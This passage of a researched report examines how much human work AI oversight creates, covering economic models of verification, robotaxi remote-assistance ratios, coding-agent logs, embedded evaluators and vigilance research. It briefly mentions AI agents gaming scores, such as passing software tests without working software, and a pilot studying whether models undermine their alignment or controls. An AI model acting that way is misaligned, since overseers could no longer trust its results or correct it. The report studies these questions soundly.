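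In one early case, in February 2026, ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent after the system passed a certification that included simulated attacks. This audit happens before deployment, so its cost is spread over every later conversation. Insurance may therefore create demand for a few specialist auditors rather than for people who approve each output.

### Workers who choose how carefully to check

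The break-even rule assumes a fixed catch rate, but the rate depends partly on how much effort the checker chooses to make. An employer who pays for six minutes of attention may get thirty seconds. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and accept the result, or give it to AI and check the result. Each extra bit of effort spent checking catches fewer additional errors. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The employer cares more than the worker does about whether the task succeeds, and less about the worker's effort.

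A small change in the effort a task takes can reverse the worker's best choice. In the paper's illustrative settings, a person succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, and the worker values success over failure at 14 units of effort. Doing the task by hand instead of leaving it to the AI raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units. Suppose two workers are so poor at checking that it is never worth the effort. One needs 1.35 units to do the task by hand and does all of it personally, while the other needs 1.45 units and hands everything to the AI without looking. The difference of 0.1 units lowers the success rate from 75 to 65 percent.

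If the AI improves enough to succeed 70 percent of the time, working by hand is worth only 0.7 units more than delegating, so the first worker also stops doing the task and accepts the AI's answers unchecked. This worker's success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent even though the employer has bought a better system.

Better checking ability can also make results worse. In the same settings, a worker who needs one unit of effort to do the task by hand will start delegating once their checking ability passes a threshold. Just above it, they put effort into checking and catch about 35 percent of the AI's errors, but the success rate still drops slightly, to about 74 percent. Delegation benefits the employer only when the worker's checking ability is higher still. The workers in the model aren't lazy or mistaken about the AI, but they bear all of the effort and only part of the loss, like the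 insurer whose customers bear the losses from its errors.

The sharp switches depend partly on how Huang and colleagues set up the model. The worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. When the model also includes a cost that rises more steeply as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of the work and the switches become more gradual, but the conflict between worker and employer remains.

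Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to one clinician reading 38 sets of chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 17 cases, compared with 15 with AI help and 14 for the AI alone. The clinician took about a third less time with AI help, and the fitted catch rate was about 9 percent. A difference of two cases is weak evidence even about this clinician, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

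The remedy they suggest is to pay workers for checking when the employer can observe it. In the model, more workers then check, and fewer do worse with AI than without it. A real employer would need some observable sign of checking. Time spent on a page is easy to record, but a worker can leave the page open without reading it.

### Can firms buy too much verification?

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds that firms do not necessarily check their AI agents' work too little, even if they ignore the harm they do to others. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose agents may divert computing capacity from useful work to earning a good score. An agent might pass a software test without delivering software that works. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes it harder to score well without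 doing the useful work.

Each owner assumes that wages will stay the same when deciding how much to spend on verification. But when all owners verify more, their agents do more useful work, firms compete for the same limited number of workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which gives the agents a little more reason to divert capacity again. Verification therefore achieves less than each owner expected. If this were the only side effect, people would be better off with slightly less verification than the market provides.

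Pinter also considers a common loss, an event that damages the whole economy and becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity. Verification then has a benefit that individual owners ignore, which may or may not outweigh the wage effect. But if firms pay for extra verification by buying slightly less AI capacity, useful output stays about the same, the risk of a common loss falls, and people are better off.

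This challenges the view of Catalini and colleagues that markets chronically undersupply verification, because they do not work out how wages would respond. The challenge is weaker where the possible harm to outsiders is large. Pinter's result also concerns spending on control in general. The workers in that model produce goods alongside AI and none are employed to check it, so a firm could follow the advice to spend more on verification by buying better tests without hiring anyone.

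## How many people the checking would employ

Oversight can become all of the human work in a process while the process employs fewer and fewer people. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model how this can happen. They treat production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or prompt an AI system and check the result, trying again until it is right. The firm can also use an AI chain, in which the AI does several steps in a row and the person checks only the last output.

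One of their examples is a data scientist who has an AI system fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report. She reads only the report, and Demirer and colleagues assume that this takes her no longer than if she had done the analysis herself. A longer chain therefore adds nothing to the time for each check, but it is more likely to fail and need another attempt. The expected cost in human time is

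time to prompt for and check the last step ÷ product of the success probabilities of all the steps.

The paper works through a job with three steps, measured in arbitrary units of human time:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI, step taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
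| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two by hand and uses AI for the third. The job takes 35.4 units, of which 4.4 are spent on prompting and checking. If the AI does all three steps in a chain, an attempt succeeds about 26 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9). The person needs 3.9 attempts on average, at 4 units each, so the job takes 15.6 units. If the AI never failed, the job would take 4 units.

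| | Human time per job | Of which oversight | Oversight's share | Output needed to keep total human hours the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 35.4 | 4.4 | 13% | 1× |
| Chained | 15.6 | 15.6 | 100% | 2.3× |
| Chained, perfect AI | 4 | 4 | 100% | 8.9× |

Oversight hours per job more than triple and then fall to slightly below where they started, even though people by then do nothing else. The rise can also be sudden. With the other numbers unchanged, the firm starts chaining once the AI succeeds at the second step about 12 percent of the time. The worker's oversight then jumps from 4.4 units to about 35, and the firm saves almost nothing. Every later improvement in the AI reduces the hours. A boom in oversight work might therefore come early, while the machines are still bad at part of the job.

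### What the chain leaves unchecked

Most of the saving comes from the first step. Checking it takes as long as doing it, so AI helps there only when the chain lets the firm skip the check. Skipping it is safe only if the person can tell from the last output that something went wrong earlier, as she always can in the model. If she instead wrongly accepted one failed attempt in five, the job would take only 9.9 units because she would send less back, but 37 percent of the work she accepted would be faulty. Counting only hours would therefore make a careless checker look very productive.

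If firms respond by adding checks in the middle of a chain, oversight will need more people than the model implies. Demirer and colleagues mention a version of the model in which each extra step adds checking time, and say chaining is still worthwhile as long as that added time is less than the step would take on its own.

The order of the steps also affects the amount of oversight. In another of the paper's examples, AI succeeds 70 percent of the time at two of a job's four steps and 30 percent of the time at the other two. If the easier and harder steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, and people spend 28 units working by hand and none on oversight. If the two easier steps are next to each other, the firm chains them, and the job takes 24.2 units, about half of them oversight.

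There is some evidence that firms and workers do chain tasks when they use AI. Demirer and colleagues combined data on the use of Anthropic's AI with lists of the tasks in each occupation, and found that the tasks people give to AI come in unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance. People also give AI fewer of the suitable tasks when those tasks are scattered through a job. A language model put the occupational tasks in order, which is a weakness, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. The study doesn't measure how long the checks take.

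### Whether demand keeps up

If human time per job falls from 35.4 units to 4, total human hours stay the same only if customers buy 8.9 times as much. That depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose human time is the only cost, as in the model, and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. With an elasticity of 1, customers would then buy 8.9 times as much, and total hours would not change.

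| Price elasticity | Total human hours after chaining | Total human hours with perfect AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% of the original | 34% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 151% | 298% |

Real products also need materials, energy, buildings and computing power, so demand would have to respond much more strongly to price to preserve the hours of human work. If human time is 40 percent of the price and the other costs stay the same, perfect AI lowers the price by only about 35 percent. Purchases would still have to rise 8.9-fold to preserve the hours, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 5. A firm with few competitors may also keep part of the saving as profit.

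Demand can grow for other reasons, such as rising incomes or a larger population. Demand roughly kept pace with output per worker at the refinery the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied, but not on American farms.

Output has to grow much less to keep the overseers employed than to keep everybody employed. In the three-step example, a perfect AI would need as many hours of oversight as the original process did if output rose by 11 percent. If output doubled, oversight hours would be 80 percent higher than at the start, but total human hours would be 77 percent lower. An industry could truthfully report rapid growth in AI oversight jobs while cutting most of its workforce.

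### A formula for the number of checkers

For approving and auditing, a rough estimate of employment needs four numbers:

people = decisions per year × share checked × hours per check ÷ hours per worker per year.

Suppose AI systems make a billion decisions a year, people check 10 percent of them at six minutes each, and a full-time worker works 1,700 hours a year. The 100 million checks would take 10 million hours and employ about 5,900 people. Checking every decision would employ about 59,000.

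If each decision used to take a person an hour, making the same billion decisions took 588,000 people. Checking a tenth of them would employ 1 percent as many people, and checking all of them would employ 10 percent as many. For checking to employ as many people as before, the number of decisions would have to grow a hundredfold in the first case and tenfold in the second.

Employing 100 million checkers at the 10 percent rate would take 17 trillion AI decisions a year, which is only about six a day for each person on Earth. AI systems might well make that many, but each check costs $3 at a wage of $30 an hour, so the checking would cost $5.1 trillion a year. By the break-even rule, employers would pay for it only if the decisions were important enough and the errors common enough, and most of what a person might ask an AI to decide each day is trivial.

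The four numbers also affect one another. As AI becomes more reliable, firms give it more decisions but check a smaller share. If decisions increase tenfold while the share checked falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the number of checkers stays at 5,900. If people checked 49 percent of the original billion decisions, the share Ahuja found for tools that state their confidence, firms would need about 29,000 checkers. The formula assumes that people spend every paid hour on checks, so firms would actually need somewhat more people.

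Monitoring needs a different calculation, because an employer pays people to be available whether or not anything happens. A year has 8,760 hours, so it takes a little over five full-time workers to staff one seat around the clock. The number of seats is the number of systems running divided by the number one person oversees (the span of oversight).

### One person and forty-three cars

Driverless taxis offer some of the clearest public figures on how many machines each person oversees. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer questions that a car sends when its software is uncertain how to proceed, and the software can reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

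Waymo has more cars per agent on duty than per agent employed, because agents work in shifts. If each agent works 1,700 hours a year, Waymo needs about 360 agents to keep 70 on duty around the clock, or one for every eight cars. Cars are also parked for part of the day, so it helps to compare agents' hours with driving hours. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, which is only a guess, human drivers would need 200,000 hours to cover that distance. The 70 agents on duty supply 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 17 hours of driving.

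The number of cars per assistant seems to have grown. A few years earlier, Waymo's rival Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to a spokesperson quoted by Gizmodo, and each car was in contact with an assistant for 2 to 4 percent of its time on the road. Those figures imply that an assistant was busy for between 30 and 80 percent of a shift. Some slack is necessary because several cars may need help at once. A large fleet needs proportionally less slack because requests even out across more cars, so each assistant can cover more cars as the fleet grows, even if the cars do not improve. The comparison with Waymo is rough because the two companies may not have counted staff in the same way.

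In Pony AI's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the Chinese operator's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, told investors that the number of vehicles per worker had "improved significantly" for both remote assistance and ground support, but he gave no figure. He also said that preparing the software for a new city used to take dozens of engineers and now takes a few people, because an automated system finds and fixes the local driving problems. Companies have an obvious interest in telling investors this, but the opposite trend would be surprising.

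Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, and all seven refused to answer. The Human Progress commentary *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* concludes from the staffing figures that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. The figures limit the total time agents can spend helping, but they are weaker evidence of the number of requests. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer one for every three miles the fleet drives. That is more often than Cruise's cars requested help, which was every four to five miles.

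Fleet growth creates few oversight jobs at these ratios of cars to agents. Waymo had 4,488 vehicles by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the February ratio, that fleet would need about 105 agents on duty, 35 more than before, for almost 1,500 extra cars. The jobs may also be overseas, where half of Waymo's remote-assistance workforce is based.

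*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide after growth in 2025. At Waymo's ratio of robotaxis to remote assistance workers, fewer than a thousand people could assist all of them. A million such jobs would require more than eight million robotaxis.

Rules can change these numbers a great deal. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement. A worldwide rule of one to three would raise the staff for those 8,000 cars from under a thousand to almost 14,000. California's new rules instead set licensing and training standards for remote staff, which affect who can do the job (California DMV, *New Autonomous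 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

Remote assistance is only part of the work that remains when a taxi has no driver. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, built cost models from observations of working services, documents and 27 expert interviews. They estimate that moving from ordinary taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent. People would have to take 2.3 to 4.2 times as many rides to keep the number of jobs the same. Salvador lists cleaning, maintenance, field response and customer support among the remaining jobs, and much of that work is not oversight. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, find that automation regroups the remaining tasks into new and existing roles.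 A worker who retrieves stranded cars might therefore do a little oversight without being called an overseer.

### Refineries and proofs

The amount of automated work one person oversees has probably grown more slowly in industrial control rooms than it can in software. At the refinery in the Bureau of Labor Statistics study, the crude oil processed per employee rose by about 58 percent in eight years, and that increase required new stills and instruments. A firm that wants one person to direct twice as many software agents only has to start more agents, if that person can keep up.

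In mathematics, one person could oversee a very large number of AI agents. Suppose that dozens of agents work under one researcher and write a long proof in a form that a computer can check step by step. Nobody then has to read everything the agents write, so the number that the researcher can oversee would depend on how much direction they need, and hardly at all on how fast the researcher can read.

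This is a poor guide to fields where no program can make the final check. Dozens of agents writing letters to patients would produce far more than one doctor could read, so reading speed would limit how many agents the doctor could oversee. The number of agents is also a poor measure, since a company can often replace ten agents with one that works ten times as long. Hours of human attention per finished piece of work would be better, but companies seldom publish that figure.

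### A trillion workers

Even a tiny human share of all work could employ everybody if the total amount of work grew enough. The blogger Lydia Nottingham makes this argument with a rough estimate that about 4 billion people now work alongside machines that do the work of another 100 billion, so people do about 4 percent of the total. By the same estimate, human labour grew about 2.5-fold between 1900 and 2020, while all work grew about 16-fold. Nottingham then imagines an economy with the equivalent of 1 trillion workers, where people in management, oversight and monitoring make up 0.04 percent of the total, "with no hit to human employment".

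The logic is sound, but the number is wrong by a factor of ten. A 0.04 percent share of a trillion workers is 400 million people, a tenth of the 4 billion who work now. If those were the only jobs, 3.6 billion people would be out of work. To keep everyone employed, humans would have to make up 0.4 percent of workers, or the economy would need 10 trillion workers.

The error makes a large difference to the span. With 4 billion overseers, each person would be responsible for about 250 machine workers and could give each of them eight minutes a week. With 400 million, the span would be about 2,500, and each machine worker would get 41 minutes of human attention a year. That would be very little supervision for a human employee, but it could be plenty for a reliable machine doing routine work. If a span of 2,500 worked as well as 250, employers would have no reason to hire the extra overseers.

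Nottingham's history is also weak support for the idea that people would work as overseers. Machines already do about 25 times as much work as people by this count, yet most people do not spend their days watching them. They do work that machines cannot yet do, or that customers want from a person. One reader objects that the argument requires enough important jobs that AI cannot do to sustain full employment, and doubts that there will be enough. Another points out that Waymo's cars no longer carry a safety driver. Neither objection refutes Nottingham's narrower claim that a falling human share of work is not enough to predict what happens to employment.

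Nottingham thinks shorter working hours are both likely and desirable. In one outcome the post describes as good, people receive a basic income and do between one and five hours of productive work a year. They set directions, check decisions in which the AI systems' confidence is low, and take responsibility for the results. If all 4 billion of today's workers did five hours a year each, all of them would be overseers, but their combined hours would equal those of about 12 million full-time employees.

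## What jobs and usage data show so far

Occupational statistics may miss a shift to oversight work, because people can take on a great deal of oversight without changing jobs. Vacancies and headcounts measure only the growth of jobs that consist mostly of oversight. Measuring the shift directly would require records of what people do hour by hour, such as work diaries or the logs of AI systems.

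Even those jobs take years to appear in the statistics. Statisticians have to define a new occupation and national offices have to adopt the definition before survey staff can sort people into it. The ILO resolution on its classification of occupations dates from 2007, long before modern AI agents existed. Different coders may count an "AI steward" hired this year under quality control, administration or software.

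So it is not surprising that official data show little so far. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, concludes that the move towards oversight is visible in experiments but "barely visible in field labor-market data". It cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that used payroll-linked records for 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. Two years after people began using AI chatbots, the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. This is good evidence against an early boom or collapse in those jobs. But the study covers chatbots rather than agents, and an accountant's recorded hours would look the same if she spent all of them checking a chatbot's work. Employment figures for young workers have the same limitation, since they show who has a job but not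 what the job involves.

Surveys of workers give a rough upper limit on the time people spend overseeing AI. Margondai and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures in which 21 percent of American workers said in late 2025 that at least some of their work was done with AI, up from 16 percent a year earlier. If those workers had spent a tenth of their time overseeing it, oversight would have made up about 2 percent of all working hours. The tenth is a guess, and AI use has probably grown since.

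Surveys that ask programmers how long they spend reviewing AI output may be unreliable. In one randomised trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, yet they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. People who misjudge their total time that badly may also misjudge the share they spend on review.

### Logs from a coding agent

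Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses logs of millions of interactions with the company's AI, Claude, so it doesn't depend on people's memory. The most useful part concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. At the time, users had to approve each of its actions unless they switched on automatic approval. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

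| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval, by user's experience | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts, by user's experience | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Experienced users approve less and interrupt more, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from deciding on every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and in this report's terms it would be a move from approving to monitoring. There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, or they may have been different from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who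 had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Users that keen may have trusted the agent from their first week.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns.

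The agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. In 35 percent of these stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asks for approval or confirmation. So part of the user's job resembles the work of Waymo's remote assistants.

Anthropic's staff intervened 39 percent less per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The total number of interventions would have stayed the same if staff had run 64 percent more sessions, but the averages do not show whether they did.

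None of these numbers measures hours of oversight. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which hardly leaves time to do anything except wait. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat. During a 45-minute turn, the user might watch every step, start a second agent or leave the desk. If the user never stepped in, the log would look the same in each case, even though the time spent monitoring could range from none to the full 45 minutes.

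Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for the most complex. These figures are less reliable than the counts of approvals and interruptions, because Claude estimated them from the context of each action. A manual check found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company calls the estimates an upper bound. But a customer's employees may also review the finished work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the results are weak evidence about law, medicine or finance.

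Anthropic sells the product it is measuring, and outsiders cannot check the logs. It concludes from them that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. Such a rule would also make its agents less attractive to buyers. The company has since acted on a similar view. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests and that a mode without routine manual review is now standard on several Anthropic plans. Changing one default setting can therefore remove a lot of approving from programmers' work long before a labour survey could record it.

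### What people decide and what the agent decides

Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the content of the work, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

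Of the four kinds of oversight, these people mostly did directing. This fits Narayanan's picture of the knowledge worker as a crane operator, but it is weak evidence of a new kind of job. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction set off around ten actions by the agent. Giving four instructions in a sitting, each covering a few file edits, is closer to using a tool than to giving a system a standing order for a month. The sample also leaves out sessions with nobody there to interact with the agent, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions, so the 70 percent figure probably overstates their part in the agent's work overall.

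People who understood the task got more work out of each instruction. In sessions the model rated as expert, an instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words in novice sessions. Novices achieved verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. If skilled overseers can direct more machine work at a time, a firm needs fewer of them for the same output.

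However, the expertise rating is partly circular, because the model based it on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. These are signs of good oversight as much as of subject knowledge. A session that went well may also have made its user look more expert.

Skill at programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they wanted. A lawyer who has an agent write a script to find missing clauses in contracts is directing a machine to program, but she would still report her occupation as lawyer in a census. Results like these make it more likely that oversight will become a small part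 of many existing occupations.

The mix of work also changed. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of the total in seven months, and the estimated value of the average session, based on freelance rates for similar work, rose by 27 percent. Both changes affect whether checking is worthwhile. If the loss from an error grows in proportion to the task's value, a 27 percent rise in value would offset a fall of about a fifth in the error rate. The study doesn't measure error rates, and its estimates of value are rough, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

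### A test across twelve countries

Economists would ideally compare countries in which many people oversee AI with countries in which few do. Malliaros and Pacheco-Jaramillo (2026), in *From Automation-Induced Job Loss to a Supervisory Economy?*, attempt something like this. They use yearly data for 12 economies, six developed and six developing, from 2014 to 2023. Their preferred model has the form

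unemployment = a × AI exposure + b × AI exposure² + c × managers' share + d × (AI exposure × managers' share) + other factors.

The managers' share is the percentage of workers in senior and middle management, which stands in for "supervisory depth". If supervisors protect a country from unemployment, c should be negative, and if they soften AI's effect in particular, d should be negative. The other factors include income per head, public transfers and research spending. The model allows for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all countries in the same year.

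Neither estimate differed significantly from zero. The estimate of c was 0.50, with a standard error of about the same size, so the data are compatible with each extra percentage point of managers going with anything from half a point less unemployment to one and a half points more. The estimate of d was slightly negative but too imprecise to interpret. Malliaros and Pacheco-Jaramillo conclude that adding layers of management is not enough to cushion early job losses, and present this as evidence against the "supervisory society" hypothesis.

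The data on managers' share of employment is hardly evidence about oversight of AI. These managers run restaurants, building sites and sales teams, and their share could double without anyone checking a machine's work. A programmer who reviews AI code all day doesn't count, because she is not a manager. Even for managers, three of the 12 countries lacked suitable figures. China's figure is the average of other emerging economies, and Canada's numbers had to be converted from the 1988 version of the international classification, which shows how slowly occupational categories change.

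The measure of AI exposure has a similar problem. It combines fixed scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI with each country's mix of industries, so it changes when workers move between industries but not when firms adopt AI. The outcome measured is unemployment, which could stay flat even if half the workforce moved into oversight. The data end in 2023, before companies used AI agents at any significant scale. The introduction includes a plan to analyze Australian job vacancies, which would have been more relevant, but the results contain only the unemployment models.

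An earlier version of the model, without the squared term, did link more supervisory employment with lower unemployment, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The text there also describes supervisory employment as the proportion of women in middle and senior management, which is a different measure again.

The journal, F1000Research, publishes its reviewers' verdicts alongside each paper. One reviewer approved this paper, one approved it with reservations, and two did not approve it, which by the journal's definition means they found fundamental flaws that seriously undermine the findings. The paper's data should not count as evidence for or against the forecast of plentiful oversight work, so the null result should not be taken to weaken that forecast.

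### Counting dedicated posts

Malliaros and Pacheco-Jaramillo's survey of earlier research repeats two growth rates for dedicated oversight posts, but both are second-hand and shouldn't carry much weight. One is 15 percent a year for AI oversight roles in the United States, which they attribute to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The other is 18 percent a year since 2020 for AI governance positions in Australia, from the government's vacancy index. They do not say how many posts either figure starts from. The Australian group includes "prompt engineers", who write instructions for AI systems and may never check the results. The American figure is hard to match to an occupation, because the official list has no separate entry for algorithm auditors.

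Even if the growth rates are right, there could still be very few jobs. Suppose the United States started with a hypothetical 10,000 dedicated AI overseers. If that number grew 15 percent a year, it would reach about 40,000 after ten years, or one in every 4,000 of today's roughly 160 million jobs. Reaching 1 percent of those jobs would take about 36 years. Vacancies also overstate growth if people leave quickly, since a firm that fills the same post three times in a year advertises it three times.

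Job titles don't show how many content moderators and reviewers of AI output oversee AI. A moderator is overseeing AI when she decides whether an automatic filter was right to remove a post, but she is judging a person's conduct when she rules on a post that another user reported. She may do both in the same hour, so a platform's total headcount would be a poor measure of oversight. People who rate chatbot answers are hard to count for the same reason, since only some of their ratings are oversight.

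Waymo has perhaps 360 remote assistants. If a thousand companies each had that many overseers, the total would be 360,000, or less than 0.01 percent of the roughly 4 billion people who work.

### Outside auditors inside the laboratories

Very few outsiders have jobs auditing the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to employees'. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company equipment and desks, and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

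A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months, or two person-years in total, studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

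These headcounts leave out the laboratories' own safety staff. They are also a poor guide to how important the work is, because one audit can cover a model that millions of people use. But this also limits how many auditors the world is likely to need. If 20 AI companies each had 50 outside auditors on site all year, that would be 1,000 auditors in total.

Expertise and cost may also limit the number of evaluators. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need skills suited to the particular system and that testing a complete agent remains expensive. Public money could change this, and Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments might support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

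The companies also control much of what the auditors see and publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls within them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could share their broadest conclusions about risk. Apollo Research says OpenAI narrowed its access during the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the six evaluators may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

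## Attention and fatigue among people who supervise machines

In the earlier example, a check is worth its cost to the insurer only if the checker catches at least 30 percent of the AI system's errors. Even a capable checker can catch fewer, for reasons that are easy to confuse.

| Mechanism | What it is | What brings it on | How the insurer's checker would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vigilance decrement** | A fall in the detection of rare signals as time spent watching increases | Time on watch | After half an hour without a faulty claim, she overlooks one she would have caught at nine o'clock |
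| **Automation bias** | A tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong | The machine's answer | She sees that an invoice contradicts the settlement and assumes the system has a reason |
| **Approval fatigue** | A loss of attention after many repeated requests for approval | The number of requests | By the sixtieth request she clicks "approve" without reading |

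An employer who wants better checking needs to know whether workers are tired or trust the system more than the invoice in front of them. Rest may help a tired worker, but there is little reason to expect it to help one who trusts the system too much.

### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces research on vigilance to 1943, when the British air force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well, but they missed more submarines as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated their work in a laboratory and published the results in 1948.

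Shalev describes the experiment in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, about once in every hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

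*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, describes a two-hour vigilance experiment in which accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly. People who took a break recovered completely. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline is usually over within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

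Mackworth also tried to motivate people. Some had to listen for a telephone message while they watched. After an hour, the message urged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Others learned in advance that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then be on high alert, but this made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude that interruptions help and that urging people to pay attention does not. The telephone call was both an interruption and an appeal, so the result doesn't show which one helped, but the failure of the danger warning supports their conclusion.

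It is less certain that attention declines in the same way among people who read AI output. In one series of experiments, observers who monitored 6 to 36 sources at once missed many signals throughout but got little or no worse over several hours. In another experiment, monitoring three displays made the decline start almost immediately. Watching a quiet dashboard is probably similar to what Mackworth's participants did, but reading a different report every ten minutes may not be.

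### Why a better machine can have a worse overseer

People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2 to 36 percent. As that share rose, people detected a higher proportion of the larger disks but also raised more false alarms.

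A person can miss a signal because she can no longer tell it from the background, because she has become less willing to report something doubtful, or because she has stopped looking. Psychologists still disagree about how much each contributes. Klein and Feltmate find good evidence that people become less willing to report doubtful signals, but warn that some apparent declines in the ability to perceive signals may be due to lapses of attention or to how researchers calculate that ability.

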